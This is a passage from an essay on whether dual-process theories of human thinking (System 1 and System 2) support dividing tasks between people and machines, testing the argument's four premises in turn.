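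If there are instead two types of processing in Evans and Stanovich's sense, the boundary between them depends on how much human working memory a task takes up. A computer doesn't have a small working memory that arithmetic fills, so multiplying 17 by 24 is no harder for it than many things we do without effort. The distinction can still help a designer see where people will tire, or make mistakes when they have to do two things at once. A hospital might reasonably give a nurse a machine that keeps track of twelve drug doses, because keeping track is hard for her and the machine would free her to attend to the patient. But the limit on her working memory doesn't show whether the machine would also read the patient's face better than she does.

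Hammond places intuition and analysis on a continuum with no natural dividing point. Since most work mixes the two, dividing it between a person who only intuits and a machine that only analyses would force both away from the mixture that suits the task. Kahneman's army interview seems to fit this view, because the interviewers' closing score was useful only after they had collected and rated the facts. A designer can still divide the work, just as a thermostat can operate without a sharp line between hot and cold, but has to choose the point by trial, and it may differ for each job.

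If Kruglanski and Gigerenzer are right that there is only one kind of process, the argument loses its psychological basis, but an employer's decision would barely change. People and machines would still each apply some rules better than others, so the employer would ask which rule suits the job and whether a person or a machine applies it more reliably. Much of the research on experts and formulas already takes this approach. Goldberg, for example, modelled each psychologist's judgments as a weighted sum of test scores without deciding whether the psychologist had used intuition.

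It is hard to say which reading is right. De Neys has argued that whether there is one kind of process or two makes no practical difference, since every theory has to explain how people move from quick thinking to slow. Dewey disagrees in *Commentary on De Neys (2021)*. She suggests asking whether extra mental effort comes on all at once or gradually. In her view, there are two types if it comes on all at once and people solve problems in interestingly different ways before and after. She thinks the burden of proof falls on those who believe in two types, and that answering the question may take studies of the brain.

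### What the premises lose without the two systems

Nobody who is deciding how to share work with a machine needs to wait for that answer. The argument's four premises depend on the two systems to very different degrees:

| Premise | What remains if there are no two systems |
| --- | --- |
| 1. People are at their best in System 1 thinking | separate claims about fires, faces, forecasts and so on, some true and some false |
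| 2. Machines work like a tireless System 2 | a claim about each kind of machine, true of a simple formula and false of a language model |
| 3. Work separates into intuitive and calculating tasks | no reason to expect the line there |
| 4. Each task should go to whichever side does it better | the same principle |

Premise 1 loses the most support if there is no single System 1. Someone who has seen a fire commander's intuition save lives may conclude that people are good at intuition, and so trust an interviewer's feeling about an applicant. That inference assumes that both intuitions come from one source. If they come from different sources, the commander's record is evidence about commanders, and perhaps about others who get quick and clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein had reached much the same conclusion without settling how many systems there are.

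Premise 2 is a claim about machines, so psychologists could not have settled it by studying people. A parole formula applies its rule without tiring whether or not people have a System 2, and language models break the rules of probability for reasons related to how they produce text. The critics' main point, that the features listed for System 2 need not occur together, applies at least as strongly to machines. A machine can do arithmetic, as System 2 does, without having the other features, such as care and a habit of checking, although the two-system distinction makes it tempting to infer them.

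If Premise 3 means that a designer can remove the calculation and leave the intuition unchanged, it fails on all four readings. This is clearest in De Neys's model, where slow thinking works by strengthening or weakening intuitions. The weaker claim that some jobs contain parts that a person and a machine can do separately still holds, and it doesn't need the two systems. For example, a radiologist and a program can divide scans by the patient's age, which has nothing to do with fast or slow thinking.

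Premise 4 doesn't depend on psychology. Someone who rejects every dual-process theory can still want the better judge to decide. People can also reject premise 4 without believing in two systems. Weizenbaum, for example, would have had no reason to change his mind if psychologists had agreed on a different number of systems.
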